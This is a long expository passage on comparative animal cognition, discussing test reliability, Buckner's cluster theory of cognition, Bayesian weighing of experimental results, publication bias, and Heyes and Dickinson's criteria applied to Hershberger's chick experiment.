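The magpie study used a type of correlation that usually gives lower values, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. A component can also be misleading. In the last row, the positive and negative correlations nearly cancel out, but the first component still explains more than a third of the variation, partly because the method can give one task a negative weight.

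The battery that gives inhibition the largest role comes from Banerjee and colleagues, who tested 22 cotton-top tamarins on 11 tasks. The tasks most closely related to the general factor were the A-not-B task (0.54), reaching round a transparent barrier (0.45) and reversal learning (0.42), all of which test inhibition. On their model, the expected correlation between two tasks is the product of their figures, which is about 0.23 for A-not-B and reversal learning. The researchers stress that all 11 figures were reliably above zero, but they calculated each as the square root of a share of variation, which can't be negative. Their simulation is better evidence, because only about 2% of runs with random scores matched the factor's success at predicting which of two monkeys would do better.

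Even when indicators correlate positively, the cause remains uncertain. Arden and Zietsch (2017) titled their commentary *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. For the same reason, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor it found in dogs as a statistical construct that needs checking against other characteristics, such as how much a dog explores.

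### How unreliable tests hide a correlation

Weak correlations may also come from poor measurement. In the 2019 pheasant study, birds that were quick to learn the green and blue task were hardly any quicker than others on the yellow and pink one (r = 0.06). If scores on two nearly identical tests correlate so weakly, we can't expect a strong correlation between scores on a test of inhibition and a test of class formation.

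The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between animals, and not from luck or error. Two tests can correlate only as far as their reliability allows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4), or 0.24. The table shows how this reduction affects the number of animals a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% threshold.

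| Reliability of both tests | Observed correlation when the true one is 0.6 | Animals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | about 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | about 32 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | about 59 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | about 134 |

A study of 22 pigeons or tamarins could easily miss a substantial relationship. We can also use the formula to estimate true correlations from observed ones. Poirier's average of 0.185 would imply a true average of about 0.46 if the tests behind it typically had a reliability of 0.4, or about 0.25 if their reliability was 0.75. Without knowing the reliability of those tests, we can't tell whether animals' cognitive abilities are moderately or only weakly related.

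This correction can also make a correlation look too strong. It assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated, which is false if a sick bird takes both on the same day. It also magnifies the effects of other lasting traits along with those of cognition, such as boldness, because a bird that is always bold will score consistently.

A better solution is to test the same animals many times. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) gave 43 apes at Leipzig Zoo a set of tasks 28 times, once every two weeks. The apes had to follow a person's gaze, find food from the rattle of a shaken cup, infer from a silent cup that the food was in the other one, and choose the larger of two amounts. In the second half of the study, they could also wait for a larger reward. Reliability was about 0.75 for most tasks and about 0.5 for choosing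 the larger amount. More than three-quarters of the reliable variation came from lasting differences between apes, and the rest came from differences that varied between sessions.

After allowing for measurement error, Bohn and colleagues found one substantial correlation in the first half of the study, between choosing the larger amount and inferring from silence. It appeared again in the second half, along with four others, though gaze following remained mostly unrelated to the other tasks. Good measurement therefore reveals relationships between tasks, but Bohn and colleagues note that lasting differences between apes in attention or motivation could also produce these correlations. The study also provides little evidence about inhibition across different tests, because an earlier task that required apes to switch strategies gave such unreliable results that the researchers replaced it.

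### When tests of flexibility disagree

Scores on some tests that researchers describe as measures of flexibility aren't positively correlated. In innovative problem solving, an animal usually has to remove an obstacle to reach food. In 2013 Griffin and colleagues found that individuals that were better at this were worse at reversal learning. Several other studies of birds found no relationship between the two, and comparisons between related species have also found negative relationships. Among great apes, orangutans did best at reaching round a barrier but worst on a puzzle that required a series of new solutions.

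An animal that keeps trying is more likely to open a puzzle box, but it will make more errors after the reversal in a reversal-learning test. Chow and colleagues found that persistence strongly predicted grey squirrels' success with a puzzle, while how often they switched tactics did not. A negative correlation between problem solving and reversal learning could therefore reflect differences in persistence rather than competition between two cognitive abilities. Such a correlation still makes Lefebvre and Sol's result harder to interpret, because they counted both innovation and reversal learning as signs of the same general ability.

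Even tests of inhibition may measure different things. Amici and colleagues first grouped five inhibition tasks together, but their statistical model fitted the data better after they put the two tasks with transparent barriers in a separate group and separated short-term from long-term memory. In the pigeon study, scores on the third, fourth and fifth reversals correlated strongly with one another (0.60 to 0.74) but hardly at all with scores on the first two. Studies that test one reversal may therefore measure a different ability from studies that test five.

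In *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures*, McCune, Blaisdell and colleagues (2023) examined whether reversal learning in great-tailed grackles measures the ability it is supposed to measure, which is a question of construct validity. They registered their plan in advance and had other scientists review it before they analysed the results. The birds went through a series of colour reversals and also learned to use two puzzle boxes, each with four ways to get food. When a grackle had mastered one option, the researchers disabled that option and timed how long the bird took to try another.

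Individual grackles were consistent from one reversal to the next, and their switching times were consistent across the colour task and both boxes. This is good evidence that reversal learning measures something lasting about a bird, and that the result doesn't depend on coloured containers. But the researchers compared switching times in seconds, so a bird that was generally slow to act might have looked inflexible on all three tasks.

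The grackle results are stronger evidence for one indicator, inhibition, than for the cluster. Colour reversals and disabled boxes both require a bird to give up a response that used to work, so agreement between them shows that inhibition can be measured in more than one way. To test the cluster, the researchers would need to compare switching with an ability such as combining the senses or learning an order. Their earlier work suggests that flexibility affects how well grackles solve the boxes in the first place, although Corina Logan's 2016 study of grackles found no relationship between problem solving and reversal learning.

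### The medial temporal lobes

Correlations alone can't show that one mechanism produces several indicators, so Buckner looks for such a mechanism in the brain. His first candidate is the mammalian medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus and some neighbouring areas. Howard Eichenbaum and Neal Cohen argued in 2001 that many brain regions can learn about single stimuli, but that the medial temporal lobes specialise in relations among stimuli. Most of the evidence linking these lobes to the indicators comes from studies of brain damage.

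This is the best evidence that the indicators occur together, because it links several of them to one part of the brain and contrasts them with a simpler kind of learning that can survive damage there. Researchers have also found that different memory systems can compete when a task engages more than one of them, which is hard to explain if all learning uses a single system. But this evidence comes from many separate studies. Since the region has several parts, the damage that affects context learning in one experiment may not be to the same circuit as the damage that affects inhibition in another.

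Inhibition is the hardest indicator to fit with the others because reversal learning also depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. In primates, switching attention from one feature to another, such as from colour to shape, depends on a different frontal area. Mice's general performance across batteries of tests also seems to depend partly on the front of the brain. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* links this performance to receptors for the chemical messenger dopamine in the medial prefrontal cortex. The medial temporal lobes may contribute to inhibition, but it clearly depends on other regions too.

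Cognitive skills can also outlast damage to the medial temporal lobes. A patient known as H.M., whose damage was severe, could still do crosswords and hold conversations, though he had trouble acquiring new cognitive skills. Buckner explains that the medial temporal lobes help to form flexible representations, which the brain later stores elsewhere. This is plausible, and it means that an experiment must test new learning, because an animal that keeps an old skill after damage is not a counterexample.

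### Distributed networks and dissociable learning systems

Buckner's second candidate is a pattern of connections instead of a place. Some neuroscientists think most cognitive abilities depend on networks spread throughout the brain, and that each region takes part in many of them. They also distrust the usual argument from brain damage. If one injury impairs ability X but not Y, and another impairs Y but not X, researchers often conclude that X and Y have separate locations. Critics reply that this inference assumes X and Y are separate modules.

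On this view, cognitive networks might share an abstract structure, such as wider connections and more hubs that coordinate distant regions. The size of the hippocampus predicts only 11.5% of the variation in cognitive flexibility, which Buckner suggests favours an explanation involving more of the brain. He cites figures of over 98% for measures of the whole cortex. Behavioural tests are so unreliable that figures this high are unlikely to apply to individual animals.

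The network proposal creates a problem for a theory of natural kinds, because the features of these networks vary continuously. There may be no boundary between cognitive and non-cognitive networks, only differences in how flexibly they process information. Buckner accepts that this may be true. He also suggests that the two proposals could be compatible, if networks become flexible enough only when they involve the medial temporal lobes during learning. That suggestion is testable, whereas an appeal to "some abstract network structure" could fit almost any result.

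In a 2018 article, the psychologists David Smith and Barbara Church argue that animals have an associative learning system, which builds up responses gradually through reward, and a dissociable explicit system, which finds rules and keeps them in working memory. In one of the experiments behind this idea, Smith and others showed macaques and people patterns of stripes that varied in width and angle. In one task, a single feature was enough to sort the patterns (for example, thick stripes belonged in one group). In the other, subjects had to combine both features in a way that is hard to state as a rule. Both macaques and people learned the one-feature task faster. In a later study, pigeons learned both kinds of task at the same rate, as if they were using a single system.

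This research is closer to the evidence the cluster theory needs than correlations between individuals are, because it compares processes within the same species. Smith and Church report that several things change together when the task changes, including what the subject learns, whether people are aware of it, and which brain systems they use. However, their boundary may not match Buckner's. Pigeons pass transfer tests for "same" and "different", which are among his signs of abstract learning, but these experiments gave no sign that pigeons have an explicit system. If both results are right, some of the eight indicators can appear without an explicit system.

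### Birds, octopuses and bees

A mechanism that exists only in mammals could not explain cognition in general. Birds are the easiest case to check, because neuroscientists agree that they have a hippocampus that shares its evolutionary origin with ours, and a recognisable version of it goes back to fish. Alan Kamil, Russell Balda and others have compared several kinds of flexibility with the size of the hippocampus in members of the crow family. But many of the abilities in the pigeon battery depend on another region. Flaim and Blaisdell note that pigeons use the nidopallium caudolaterale, the bird equivalent of the prefrontal cortex, to hold a stimulus in memory for a few seconds. It is therefore an open question in birds, as in mammals, whether one structure is enough to explain these abilities.

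Octopuses and bees have no hippocampus, but Buckner points to the octopus's vertical lobe and the bee's mushroom bodies, which specialists have compared with the medial temporal lobes in architecture and connections. He also reports that several forms of flexibility occur together in these animals. Since these structures evolved separately from ours, what they share with a hippocampus would have to be a way of processing information. Buckner suggests comparing them at the level of detail used in models of how the hippocampus computes.

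Bees can learn negative patterning, but this is weak evidence of cognition because an associative model can explain it with a single extra unit. A description general enough to cover both this unit and a chimpanzee's hippocampus might also cover many systems that Buckner would not call cognitive. Octopuses solve more complicated problems, but problem solving is not one of the eight indicators, and in birds and squirrels it can depend heavily on persistence. Buckner leaves open the possibility that bees and octopuses are borderline cases. To settle the matter, researchers could disable the bee's mushroom bodies or the octopus's vertical lobe and see whether context sensitivity, rapid reversal and transfer between the senses decline together while simple conditioning remains.

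### Whether cognition is one kind of process

The philosopher Colin Allen doubts that scientists need cognition to be a natural kind. In 2006 he argued that cognitive processes have a family resemblance but no shared essence. In a 2017 article he defended pluralism, the view that scientists can use "cognition" in different ways for different purposes. He pointed out that biologists do their work well without an agreed definition of life. A psychologist who studies how jays remember their food stores doesn't have to decide whether "cognition" should also cover odour learning in bees.

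Buckner also considers the stronger view that scientists should drop the term "cognition" and study specific capacities such as transitive inference or spatial memory. These capacities use different information and follow different principles, and researchers have studied them in species with different brains and ways of life. The weak correlations in test batteries and the separate frontal areas involved in inhibition make this view more attractive. On this view, a psychologist who wants to know whether a rat remembers a chamber should test that directly, and gains nothing by also asking whether the memory is "cognitive".

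Buckner replies that specific capacities can be real kinds and still belong to a broader one, as gold and nickel are both metals. He expects cognitive processes to vary in flexibility, so his view doesn't require every indicator to rise and fall together. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, add another reason not to infer too much from specialised skills. Some develop automatically with fixed content, but others begin as general learning and become specialised through practice. An adult animal with separate skills might therefore have acquired them all with the same mechanism.

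This answers Allen only in part. He can agree that some broad category exists and still deny that it is the one scientists mean, or need, when they use the word "cognition". The reply is more effective against the proposal to drop the term, because a broad kind would be useful for predicting one ability from another. If a rat's memory of a chamber belonged to such a kind, a researcher who found the memory sensitive to context would have reason to expect it to be easy to revise too.

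The data published since Buckner's paper don't yet support predictions of that sort. Individuals' scores on different tasks correlate positively on average, as he hoped, but motivation or general skill at associative learning could produce that correlation. None of the batteries described here measures all eight indicators, and some of the tasks that correlate weakly with the rest, such as following a person's gaze, are not on his list. The evidence about inhibition is more damaging, because this indicator seems to cover several abilities that rely on different parts of the brain.

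Buckner's method would let him drop inhibition from the list, and Boyd calls a loss of this kind only a "modest embarrassment". But Buckner would then lose part of his basis for excluding conditioned taste aversion. The theory also needs a limit on which findings it can accommodate by dropping an indicator. If rats with damage to the hippocampus could no longer learn about contexts but could still learn new orderings and reversals and transfer what they learned between the senses, removing context sensitivity from the list would not be enough, because the hippocampus would explain only that indicator and the theory would need a different mechanism for the rest.

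## Weighing the results into a judgement

Correlations between tests are mostly weak, so we can't infer much about how an animal would do on one test from its success on another. Researchers usually have to judge a species on a mixture of passes and failures from tests of very different quality. To combine these results using probability theory, they have to estimate how likely each result would be if the process were cognitive, and how likely if it were associative.

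### How much a pass should count

In this invented example, a researcher starts by giving a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a behaviour comes from a cognitive process, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that it comes from associative learning. A researcher who accepts Morgan's Canon might give the cognitive hypothesis a lower starting probability. The animal has a 0.8 probability of passing an ordinary test if the process is cognitive, and 0.4 if it is associative. A pass is therefore twice as probable under the cognitive hypothesis, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

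In 100 imaginary cases, 20 are cognitive and 80 are associative. The animal passes in 16 of the cognitive cases and 32 of the associative ones. A third of the 48 passes come from cognitive cases, so one pass raises the probability of cognition from 0.2 to 0.33.

| Result | Cognitive cases with this result | Associative cases with this result | Probability that the process is cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
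| One pass on an ordinary test | 16 | 32 | 0.33 |
| Three independent passes | 10.2 | 5.1 | 0.67 |
| Three passes that share one confound | 16 | 32 | 0.33 |
| One pass on a strict transfer test | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |

If the tests are independent, an associative learner that has passed one is no more likely than before to pass the next. Each pass then doubles the odds of a cognitive process, and three passes raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.67.

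Three passes are much weaker evidence of cognition if the tests share a confound, an uncontrolled feature of the procedure that can produce a pass by itself. Suppose the experimenter unintentionally glances at the correct container in every test. An animal that has learned to follow the glance will keep passing, so the later tests don't exclude any of the associative learners that passed the first. If the cognitive animals also keep passing, the probability that an animal with three passes is cognitive stays near 0.33.

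The strict transfer test is harder for every animal, but especially for associative learners. Associative learners pass it with probability 0.1, compared with 0.6 for cognitive animals, so one pass is almost as strong evidence of cognition as three independent passes on ordinary tests.

Several tests can share the same confound. In *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) gave kea, a species of New Zealand parrot, a choice between two hidden tokens that experimenters had drawn from jars of rewarding and unrewarding ones. The birds took account of the proportions in the jars, a barrier inside the jars, and one experimenter's bias towards rewarding tokens. After publication, Bastos and Taylor realised that the birds might sometimes have seen a token between the experimenter's fingers, which could have helped them in any of these tests. Their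 *Addendum* (2020) describes a frame-by-frame check of the 432 trials, out of 720, in which the video showed both hands. A token's colour was visible in only 10. That is too few to explain the birds' success if the other 288 trials were similar, but those trials could not be checked from the video.

Researchers seldom know the probabilities that the calculation needs. They can estimate how likely a result is under an associative account by simulating an associative model on the same task, but its probability under a cognitive account is often a guess. The method is therefore better for comparing the strength of different tests than for producing a final number.

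### When a failure counts for little

By the same figures, cognitive animals fail the strict transfer test 40% of the time, so a failure is weaker evidence against cognition than it may seem.

| Test the animal fails | Cognitive cases that fail | Associative cases that fail | Probability that the process is cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 4 | 48 | 0.08 |
| Strict transfer test | 8 | 72 | 0.10 |
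| Strict transfer test, when half of the animals can't follow the procedure | 14 | 76 | 0.16 |

An animal that had passed three independent tests and then failed the strict one would end up at 0.47, down from 0.67.

In the last row, half of the animals of each kind fail because the procedure doesn't suit them. A failure then hardly changes the starting probability of 0.2, so poor test design can make failures almost uninformative. A pass still raises the probability to 0.60, because the unsuitable procedure removes the same proportion of passes from both groups.

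*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes apes that had to use a tool to get food from a trap tube similar to the one Seed and colleagues gave to rooks. The apes learned much faster once the experimenters let them pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away. They also passed a control in which the experimenters turned the tube over, making the trap harmless. Anyone who had seen only the version that required pushing would have underestimated the apes.

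Comparisons between apes and children have a similar weakness. In the studies that *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists, the experimenters tested apes in cages and children outside them, and the two groups also differed in age and preparation. Apes did worse, but because of these differences researchers can't attribute the gap to species.

Bastos and Taylor recommend a baseline task that requires the same perception and handling as the real test but not the ability in question. Practice at tracking hands served as the baseline for New Caledonian crows on the A-not-B task, and afterwards they did about as well as great apes. The failure of ring doves is more informative because they passed a simpler version of their test. They can find a reward they have seen someone hide, but they lose track of it when it moves inside a container. Unfamiliarity with hidden food is therefore a poor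 explanation, although the harder version may also demand more memory.

### Signature testing

Even when an animal passes a fair test, it can be unclear how it did so. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this a "many-to-one mapping problem", because many processes can produce the same behaviour. They contrast success testing, which measures only whether an animal can solve a problem, with signature testing, the search for characteristic errors, biases and limits that Halina also recommends.

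In the kea task, for example, an animal could choose the better jar by comparing proportions, avoiding the jar with more bad tokens, or seeking the jar with more good ones. The following two choices, which use invented numbers, distinguish these methods.

| Left jar | Right jar | Choice by proportions | Choice by avoiding bad tokens | Choice by seeking good tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 good, 4 bad | 5 good, 2 bad | Left | Right | Left |
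| 20 good, 20 bad | 5 good, 1 bad | Right | Right | Left |

Each method leads to at least one right choice, but only comparing proportions leads to both. The other two methods lead to different mistakes. According to Bastos and Taylor, capuchin monkeys appear to avoid the jar with more bad items, whereas great apes and kea compare proportions.

The absence of an expected limit can also be evidence of how an animal solves a problem. Bastos and Taylor describe New Caledonian crows that used one tool to get another, and the second tool to get food, although they could not see all the parts of the problem at once. Crows that could only react to the next object in view should have failed, so these birds must have relied on some memory of what was where.

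A signature is useful only if the rival explanation predicts a different one. Pigeons that had learned to order pictures of one, two and three shapes could also order pictures of up to nine, and they were faster and more accurate when the numbers were further apart. Bastos and Taylor consider this distance effect a clear sign that pigeons represent numbers on an ordered scale. But graded associative values can also produce a distance effect, as they can in transitive inference. The birds' success with four to nine shapes is better evidence, because they had not been trained on those numbers.

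Signature testing also needs good data on what animals cannot do, but researchers have collected much less of this. In *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, Howard and Barron say this is partly because failures are hard to interpret and publish.

### A profile along several dimensions

An animal may compare proportions well and still be poor at learning from others, so a single verdict on its cognition can hide a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Starzak and Gray's complaint that researchers ask "over and over again" whether animals have complex abilities or only simpler ones. For understanding of cause and effect, Starzak and Gray would replace the yes-or-no question with a position on three dimensions:

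- **Sources:** whether the animal can learn about causes from its own actions, from the actions of others, and from events that no one brings about.
- **Integration:** how well it combines information of different kinds and from different sources.
- **Explicitness:** how flexibly it can use the information, for example to reach the same goal by a new method.

New Caledonian crows learn well from their own actions and can judge an object's weight from how it moves in a breeze, but they show no ability to imitate other crows. Piping plovers combine many cues to decide whether an animal is a predator, but then they have only one response, which is to feign a broken wing. They would therefore score high on integration and low on explicitness.

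Profiles let researchers agree about what an animal can do before they argue over whether it "understands" causes. If they plotted many species and found a wide gap between two groups, they would also have a reason to draw a line there.

The main obstacle is measurement, because Starzak and Gray have no agreed way to turn behaviour into a score. They suggest averaging the parts of each dimension. On a scale from 0 to 1, an animal that scores 1 for two sources of information and 0 for the third would average 0.67. An animal that scores 0.67 for all three would have the same average, although the two would fail at different tasks. Reporting the parts separately would be safer.

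Buckner's eight indicators could form a profile of this kind. Western scrub jays would do well on context sensitivity because of the experiment with crickets. They would rank below pinyon jays on monotonic integration and inhibition, because Bastos and Taylor report that pinyon jays outperform them in transitive inference and reversal learning. The profile would still be useful even if the indicators turned out to have separate mechanisms.

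### Evidence from evolution and ecology

Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017) argue in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* that when experiments can't separate two explanations, researchers should consider evolutionary and ecological evidence instead of automatically preferring the simpler process. If distantly related animals have evolved the same ability in similar environments, another species in that kind of environment is more likely to have it too. In the invented example, such evidence might raise the starting probability from 0.2 to 0.4. One pass on an ordinary test would then bring it to 0.57 instead of 0.33.

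Scrub jays and cuttlefish may have evolved similar memories for food because both depend on food supplies that fluctuate. A biologist who discovered an unrelated animal whose food supply also fluctuated would have some reason to expect a similar memory. But if associative learning explains the results from jays and cuttlefish, those results provide no support for a cognitive process in the new species.

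It can also be hard to tell which feature of the environment matters. Pinyon jays live in flocks of up to 500 birds, and western scrub jays in small family groups, which fits the idea that social life favours cognition. But many cephalopods, the group that includes cuttlefish and octopuses, live short, solitary lives. *Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information* found that giraffes learned a task like the kea's in an average of 1.2 sessions, compared with 3.9 for kea, although giraffes have smaller brains for their size. If animals with such different bodies and habits share the ability, it may be so widespread that a species' environment does little to predict it.

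According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Griffiths thinks it takes more evidence to establish that two species evolved an ability separately than that they inherited it from a common ancestor. Researchers would have to know what problems the ancestors of each species faced and how their development limited the possible solutions, and they rarely know either.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, make a more basic objection by rejecting the assumption that cognition is a general kind of computation, for which the senses merely supply the input and the muscles carry out the result. Some visual areas of the human brain also take part in working memory and processing numbers, so it is unclear where seeing ends and cognition begins. If cognition depends this closely on the body, a crow and an ape may solve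 the same problem with very different processes. Barton and Barrett also suspect that researchers choose which abilities to look for by thinking about humans. For example, biologists have called crows "feathered apes" but do not make the reverse comparison.

This objection still allows us to predict what an animal can do from how it lives. It is more damaging to the inference that two species use the same process if they succeed at the same task. Buckner would need this inference to group birds, apes and octopuses together.

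### How the published record misleads

All these methods depend on which results researchers publish. Suppose five laboratories independently give an ordinary test to the same species, and the species passes twice and fails three times. With the invented figures, the full record lowers the probability of a cognitive process from 0.2 to 0.04. If only the two passes are published, a reader will calculate a probability of 0.50.

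Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021), in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, asked researchers how often their results go unpublished. They invited 1,001 people who had recently published in animal cognition journals, and 210 completed the survey. The typical respondent had published, or expected to publish, 80% of their studies. The reasons they gave most often for not publishing a study were inconclusive results, flawed designs and negative results. Some of these decisions were sensible, since a flawed study can mislead, but a researcher may also look harder for flaws after an unwelcome result.

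The respondents trusted themselves more than their colleagues. About 72% said they rarely or never used questionable practices, such as running many analyses and reporting only the significant ones, but 81% thought other researchers used them sometimes or often. At least one of these impressions is probably wrong. The respondents expected 65 of 100 typical studies in their own area to succeed if repeated with samples of the same size. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually worried about such problems.

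Small samples make the published results even less reliable. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues re-examined 28 papers that each combined the results of many studies of learning, memory and decision-making. They estimated the studies' statistical power, which is the probability of getting a significant result if the effect is real. Power averaged 17%, or 9% after they corrected for publication bias. Of 31 average effects that had been significant, 18 were no longer significant after the correction. The correction may sometimes be too large, because small studies can report larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as more sensitive methods.

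Low power weakens the evidence from both passes and failures. When there is no effect, about 5% of studies will reach significance by chance. With a power of 9%, a significant result is only 1.8 times as likely when the effect is real as when it is not (9 divided by 5). A non-significant result is 0.96 times as likely (91 divided by 95), so it is almost no evidence either way. Bastos and Taylor therefore recommend Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of data.

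Replication should help, but a single replication is often inconclusive. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, warn against expecting results just under the usual threshold of p = 0.05 to replicate consistently. Even if the original study had measured the effect exactly, a replication with the same sample size would have only about a 50% chance of reaching that threshold.

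Researchers also have to decide what counts as a replication. *Replications in Comparative Psychology* (Halina, 2021) and *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* (Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton, 2021) approach replication as resampling, in which a new study draws a fresh sample of, for example, animals, stimuli or places. Bird and Emery's last experiment used new stimuli but the same rooks, so the next step would be to test another colony.

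Replicating a result in a new colony may require a different apparatus, so a failure could mean either that the first result was wrong or that the new method was unsuitable. Boyle (2021) argues that replications in this field are often ambiguous for reasons like this. The problem is smaller if researchers change one thing at a time and include a baseline task.

### Explanations devised after the result

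An explanation can also look stronger than it is because someone devised it after seeing the data. Suppose that before an experiment, four associative accounts of a behaviour are equally plausible. One gives the animal a 0.7 probability of passing, and the other three each give it 0.3, so the probability of a pass under associative learning is the average, 0.4. If the animal passes, 0.4 is still the right figure for associative learning as a whole, because nobody knew beforehand which account to choose. A critic who instead used the successful account's figure of 0.7 would make the pass seem nearly worthless as evidence of cognition. The pass does make that account more plausible than the other three, and the critic can now test it on something new.

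Fletcher and Carruthers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly object that the learned rules Tomasello and Call rejected as an explanation of chimpanzees' social behaviour can only "predict" a finding after it has been discovered. The same standard applies to those who favour cognitive explanations. If they blame an unsuitable procedure only after an animal has failed, they should show that the animal passes with a better one.

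### Anthropomorphism and anthropofabulation

People's expectations about minds can bias both the probability they start with and how they read each result. One such bias is anthropomorphism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Sara Shettleworth, defines as attributing human qualities to other animals, usually with the implication that there is no sound reason for it. The tendency is strong. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and almost all of them described the shapes as if they were people, for instance as chasing or fighting one another.

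A human-like description may still be correct. The primatologist Frans de Waal defends anthropomorphism as a source of hypotheses, as long as researchers consider the animal's way of life and test their ideas. Mike Dacey thinks a general ban would be the wrong remedy for the bias. He suggests imagining intelligent behaviour in an animal we seldom credit with a mind, such as an insect. If a researcher would accept an associative explanation for an ant but not for a chimpanzee that did the same thing, the chimpanzee's resemblance to us may be influencing the researcher's judgement too much.

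Buckner describes an opposite error, "anthropofabulation", which combines the assumption that human abilities are the standard for all minds with an exaggerated view of how well humans think. Shettleworth points out that simple, unconscious and sometimes irrational processes govern much of human behaviour too. For example, a critic who required a pigeon to reason consciously about order in a transitive inference test would be holding it to a higher standard than the adults in Green and colleagues' experiment had to meet.

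An inflated standard makes failures count too heavily against cognition. If researchers assume that a truly cognitive animal would always pass the strict transfer test, a single failure reduces the probability of cognition to zero. With a realistic pass rate of 0.6, a failure lowers it only from 0.2 to 0.1. Researchers can check their assumption by giving people the same test, with the same amount of training and no spoken instructions, and counting how many fail.

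## What the indicators show about beliefs, desires and consciousness

A researcher who concludes that a rat's fear of a chamber is probably cognitive needs a further premise to conclude either that the rat believes the chamber is dangerous or that it feels afraid. These three conclusions are easy to confuse because words such as "fear", "expect" and "want" can express all of them.

| Conclusion | What it means | Premise it needs |
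|---|---|---|
| The process is cognitive | The process flexibly uses representations of relations among stimuli | The indicators mark a single kind of process |
| The animal has beliefs and desires | It acts because of what it takes to be true and what it wants | The action depends on what these states are about |
| The animal is conscious | It has experiences, such as pain or the look of red | The ability that the animal has shown does not occur without experience |

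Some of these conclusions could be true of an animal without the others being true. A chick could feel hungry without having any belief about how to get food. A rat could want a pellet and believe that pressing a lever produces one, without being able to form categories or put items in order.

### Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria

Philosophers call a mental state intentional if it is about something, as a belief about a lever is. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to test whether an animal's action comes from such states. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates the idea as a requirement that the action result from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action causes that outcome. This leads to two criteria.

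- **Belief:** the action must change when it no longer causes the outcome.
- **Desire:** the action must change when the outcome loses its value.

Heyes and Dickinson argued that observing an animal in the wild is seldom enough to apply these criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wanted to know what the animal would have done if its circumstances had differed in specific ways, and finding this out usually takes an experiment.

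Each criterion tests for something that a simpler explanation doesn't predict. For example, an animal may approach food because classical conditioning has made the sight of it attractive, or press a lever out of habit because the lever has come to trigger pressing.

| Explanation | If the action stops causing the outcome | If the outcome loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned attraction to a cue | The action persists while the cue still signals the outcome | The action can decrease |
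| Habit | The action persists, at least for a while | The action persists until the animal experiences the changed outcome |
| Belief and desire | The action decreases once the animal learns of the change | The action decreases once the animal learns of the change |

### The looking-glass test

A chick that runs to a bowl of food seems to believe that running will get it there. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 chicks in a runway where running toward the food did not always get them to it. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's story, in which Alice can reach a thing only by walking away from it.

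A tracking device moved the food cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If one of these chicks stood 8 cm from the cup and walked 8 cm towards it, the cup moved 16 cm and the gap doubled. If the chick walked 8 cm away from it, the cup caught up. For the control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking twice the usual distance towards it.

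Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. In some groups only the cup moved, while in others the visible surroundings moved with it. At the end, Hershberger switched off the tracking device and gave every chick ten trials with a stationary cup.

| What moved | Distance compared with the chick's | Success with a moving cup | Success with a stationary cup |
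|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and surroundings | Twice as far | 22% | 97% |
| Cup only | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup and surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup only | Half as far | 99% | 100% |

The chicks' success with a stationary cup rules out weakness or lack of appetite as the cause of their failures. The control groups' success shows that a moving cup alone did not stop chicks from reaching the food. When the cup receded, many chicks drove it away by chasing it. Five of the ten chicks whose surroundings moved with the receding cup never managed four successes in a row, even when they started only 7.6 cm from the food.

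Some of the others learned part of the solution. When only the cup moved, they learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape on the wall that marked where they and the cup would meet, but then they began to turn towards the cup too early, and their success declined again. One chick in the harder condition did much better, succeeding on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stepped sideways with its head up until a piece of tape above the cup was straight ahead, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others.

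By Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, the chicks' approach was not intentional, because it continued even though it kept the food out of reach. Hershberger instead proposes that the chick selects something to approach, and its muscles then work automatically to make that thing look larger. When walking forward makes the cup look smaller, this automatic correction keeps the chick walking forward, which makes the cup look smaller still, like a thermostat wired backwards that turns the heating up as the room gets hotter. The experiment therefore counts against the chick having a belief about the effect of walking, but the chick could still have wanted the food.

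The experiment is also limited evidence about chickens in general, because the chicks were less than a week old when testing began and had hardly walked anywhere. A chick might know what to do and still fail to do it, just as a driver learning to reverse with a trailer may know that the steering wheel has to turn the "wrong" way and still turn it the usual way. But the chicks had 100 trials to adjust, and when only the cup moved, every chick improved for a while and then got worse.

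### Outcome devaluation

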